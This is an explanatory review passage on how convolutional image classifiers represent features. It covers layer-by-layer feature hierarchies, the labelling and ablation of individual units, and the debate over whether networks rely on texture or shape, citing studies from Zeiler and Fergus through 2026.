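The most influential conclusion from the pictures is that a convnet recognizes objects in stages. Early layers detect edges, and later layers combine them into textures, then parts such as wheels and eyes, and then whole objects. Hadji and Wildes repeated a shorter version, from edges to parts to objects, in their 2018 review. The idea is older than AlexNet, but Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet pictures of layers 2 to 5 of ZFNet seemed to confirm it.

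| Layer | What they saw | Examples | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | None named | 27 pixels |
| 3 | Textures | Mesh patterns, text | 75 pixels |
| 4 | Patterns more specific to a class | Dog faces, birds' legs | 107 pixels |
| 5 | Entire objects in different poses | Keyboards, dogs | 139 pixels |

These descriptions are weak evidence because they cover only the nine strongest activations of each feature map in a random subset, and the people who wrote them also designed the method. Much of the detail in a deconvnet picture also comes from the photograph.

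The architecture also accounts for some of the progression. A value in layer 2 depends on a region of the image at most 27 pixels wide and high, so no picture from that layer can show a whole dog close up, whatever the network has learned. A value in layer 5 can depend on more than half the width of the image, so a unit there that responded only to fur could still produce nine pictures of dogs.

The idea of a feature hierarchy combines three claims that need different evidence: features grow more complex with depth, single units match concepts people have words for, and the network recognizes an object by its parts in their normal arrangement. The images bear mainly on the first two. Even a perfect image of what a wheel detector responds to wouldn't show whether recognizing a car depends on the wheels being under it.

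### Do features grow more complex with depth?

Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that didn't depend on interpreting pictures. They kept only the lower layers of ZFNet, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their output. A linear classifier can only add up weighted features, so its accuracy shows how well the layers below it separate the categories. They used 30 training images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256, a larger collection of the same kind.

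| Layers kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 1 to 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 1 to 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Having more features doesn't explain the rise in accuracy, since layer 1 outputs 290,400 numbers after pooling and layer 5 only 9,216. However, fewer features may be easier to learn from with about 3,000 training images, and there was no comparison with untrained layers of the same sizes. Learning clearly matters, though, because a convnet trained from scratch on Caltech-101 reached only 46.5% accuracy.

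This test shows that later features are more useful for telling categories apart, but not what they respond to, since a feature can be useful without being a part or an object. Yu and colleagues examined this more directly by arranging image patches on a plane so that patches with similar activations in a layer of VGG lay close together. In the first layer of the fourth block, neighbouring patches shared a texture or simple shape, such as fur, water or slanted lines. In the last layer of the fifth block, they showed the same kind of thing, such as cars, insects or dog faces. The units most active for the cars included ones for windows, bonnets and wheels. The method uses all of a layer's units, but the researchers published only three regions of each plane.

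Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Small transformations had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7. The probability of the correct class was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry. They had trained the network on shifted and mirrored crops but not rotated ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

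Zeiler and Fergus also reported that the lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training images), while the upper layers needed 40 to 50. This suggests that the network learns simple features before complex ones, but the evidence is again a set of deconvnet pictures. Each picture shows the training image with the strongest activation, so it can change abruptly when a different image produces a stronger one.

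The claim that the layers form a hierarchy of features has held up best of the three. The later dispute concerns what the upper layers contain, and hardly anyone argues that they still detect only edges.

### Counting what the units detect

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe the units in two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the region where it responded. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The researchers planted three images that did not belong to catch careless answers.

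In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Among these units, simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers, and objects and scenes became more common in the later ones. In the network trained on ImageNet, object parts were most common around the fourth convolutional layer. This pattern is close to what Zeiler and Fergus had described, and it is based on the judgements of people with no stake in the result.

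The scene network was trained without object labels, yet 141 of the 256 units in its last pooling layer detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units for an object correlated moderately with how often the object appeared (0.54) and strongly with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene (0.84), which suggests that the network learned the objects its task required. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

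They also covered parts of a photograph with a small patch, in about 5,000 positions, to measure how much of the photograph each unit used. In the ImageNet network, the region a unit used grew from 18 pixels across after the first pooling step to 70 after the last, where the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels across. An image cropped to that full receptive field therefore shows a great deal that hardly affects the unit.

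Asking workers is slow, and their descriptions are hard to compare between networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) therefore used the automatic overlap score described in the previous section. In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

Human raters checked the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the table, a unit counts as interpretable if raters agreed with a description a person had written for it.

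| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Share of these whose automatic label also fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

The automatic score is least reliable in the first layer because the list of concepts has few good words for what those units detect. The list includes 584 objects and 234 parts but only 47 textures and 11 colours. A count of distinct concepts can therefore rise with depth partly because the list has more names for objects. This imbalance doesn't explain why the early layers match so few objects.

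In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar score to a VGG trained on scenes, a deeper network that allows a finer comparison. In the first layer of its last block, units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Two layers later, they matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The number of parts peaked before the number of objects, as expected under the hierarchical account.

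The same order does not appear within a single layer during training. Units in the fifth layer of AlexNet did not become texture detectors before they became object or part detectors. Bau and colleagues found that object and part detectors began to emerge in that layer after 10,000 batches of 256 images, or about one pass through the training set.

A network also doesn't need nameable units to be accurate. The rotated layer in the previous section matched 80% fewer concepts but was about as useful for classification. Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate on scenes (50.5% instead of 50.0%) but left it with significantly fewer concept detectors.

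### Removing the detectors

A unit that responds to snow may still have no effect on the network's decision. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested this by setting units in VGG's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. Results were similar for other scenes.

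Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. This may help resolve a dispute described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). An earlier study had found that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the damage can be limited to a few classes.

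Zhou and colleagues had obtained related evidence by removing objects from photographs one by one. At each step they chose the object whose removal lowered the score for the correct label least, and they stopped when the network's predicted label changed. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs.

For convnets trained on scenes, there is good evidence that many units match familiar concepts and that the network uses them. The general claim about single units is less settled. By 2025, researchers had extended the term "unit" from neurons and feature maps to directions in a layer's activations and the features of sparse autoencoders, as in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). In October 2026, Cammarata revived the case for single neurons, but mostly with evidence from language models.

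### Cats with elephant skin

The ski resort experiment does not show whether the network uses the arrangement of the parts. A network could add up evidence for snow, mountains and trees regardless of where they are, and it could recognize a dog from fur and eyes in the same way.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convnets go by an object's shape at all. They listed deconvnet pictures among the evidence for the common view that they do. To separate the two cues, they used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then chose among 16 categories. The measure, called shape bias, is

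shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People identified an image of a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks usually classified it as an elephant. Different training data could reverse this bias toward texture. Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

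### Classifiers that see only small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a network can classify ImageNet images well with little information about how their parts are arranged. Its BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process one small patch at a time. The network computes class scores for every patch and averages them, so rearranging the patches doesn't change the result.

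A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet, compared with about 93% for a normal ResNet-50. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. The strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, often came from patches showing fingers on a greenish background, because people like to pose with their catch.

BagNets are consistent with the claim that networks detect parts, since a 33-pixel patch can hold an eye or a beak, but they show that a classifier doesn't need to combine these parts for ImageNet. On the repainted photographs, where local texture doesn't help, the BagNet design reached only 48.9% accuracy, while a normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

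Brendel and Bethge also tested whether normal convnets work like BagNets by scrambling photographs with a texture synthesis program. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images very hard to recognise. The test favours VGG, because the program matches statistics of a convnet's activations.

A better test covers several separate patches, first one at a time and then all together. If S is the class score, a classifier that simply adds up local evidence satisfies

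S(x) − S(x with all patches covered) = Σᵢ [S(x) − S(x with patch i covered)]

For VGG-16, the two sides agreed closely when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The gap was larger for deeper networks, so they seem to combine distant parts of an image more.

### Replies to the texture result

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced texture bias mainly to the training data. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as well as the small ones. But standard ImageNet training crops photographs at random, which often cuts the object's outline. With gentler crops and added blur, noise and colour changes, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, though its accuracy on ImageNet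 fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

They also found that AlexNet's convolutional layers contain more information about shape than its classifications reflect. A linear classifier on the last of these layers identified the shape in 77.9% of the repainted images and the texture in 65.6%. Accuracy for shape fell in the fully connected layers. This fits the inversions by Mahendran and Vedaldi, in which the upper layers kept an object's parts but lost their positions.

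Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the repainted images because the texture covers the background as well as the object and often includes pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after each removal.

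| | Cut into 9 squares and shuffled | Cut into 36 squares and shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convnets rely mostly on local shape, the outlines of small parts. But their comparison with texture was unequal, because by their own measures smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape.

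The fall to 27.6% doesn't show that ResNet-50 needs the parts in order either, because even a BagNet would probably do badly here. The 36 squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts would leave only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel patches intact. The first column is more informative. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy with nine large pieces out of place, so it can usually do without the overall arrangement. People can too, at least on these photographs, most of which the researchers chose because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them.

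*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the repainted images are hard to recognize. When networks could answer with any of their usual classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias does not reflect such low scores because it is a ratio. A network that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that correctly names 80% and 20%.

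The replacement test by Kim and colleagues shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how high the network ranks the right class. ResNet-50 was almost exactly balanced, with a texture preference of 0.49 instead of 0.77. Among networks with this architecture, the more accurate ones were better at recognizing both shape and texture. However, Kim and colleagues picked ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, so the balance partly reflects their choice. A network that can recognize a shape on its own also may not use it in an ordinary photograph.

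The strong form of the texture claim is therefore in doubt, but so is the idea that ordinary convnets recognize objects by assembling their parts. Newer training methods may bring networks closer to doing so. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, while networks trained with help from language shift towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift in a network trained to favour edges. When images were cut into squares and shuffled, this network lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one as the squares became smaller, which suggests that it depended more on how the pieces fit together.
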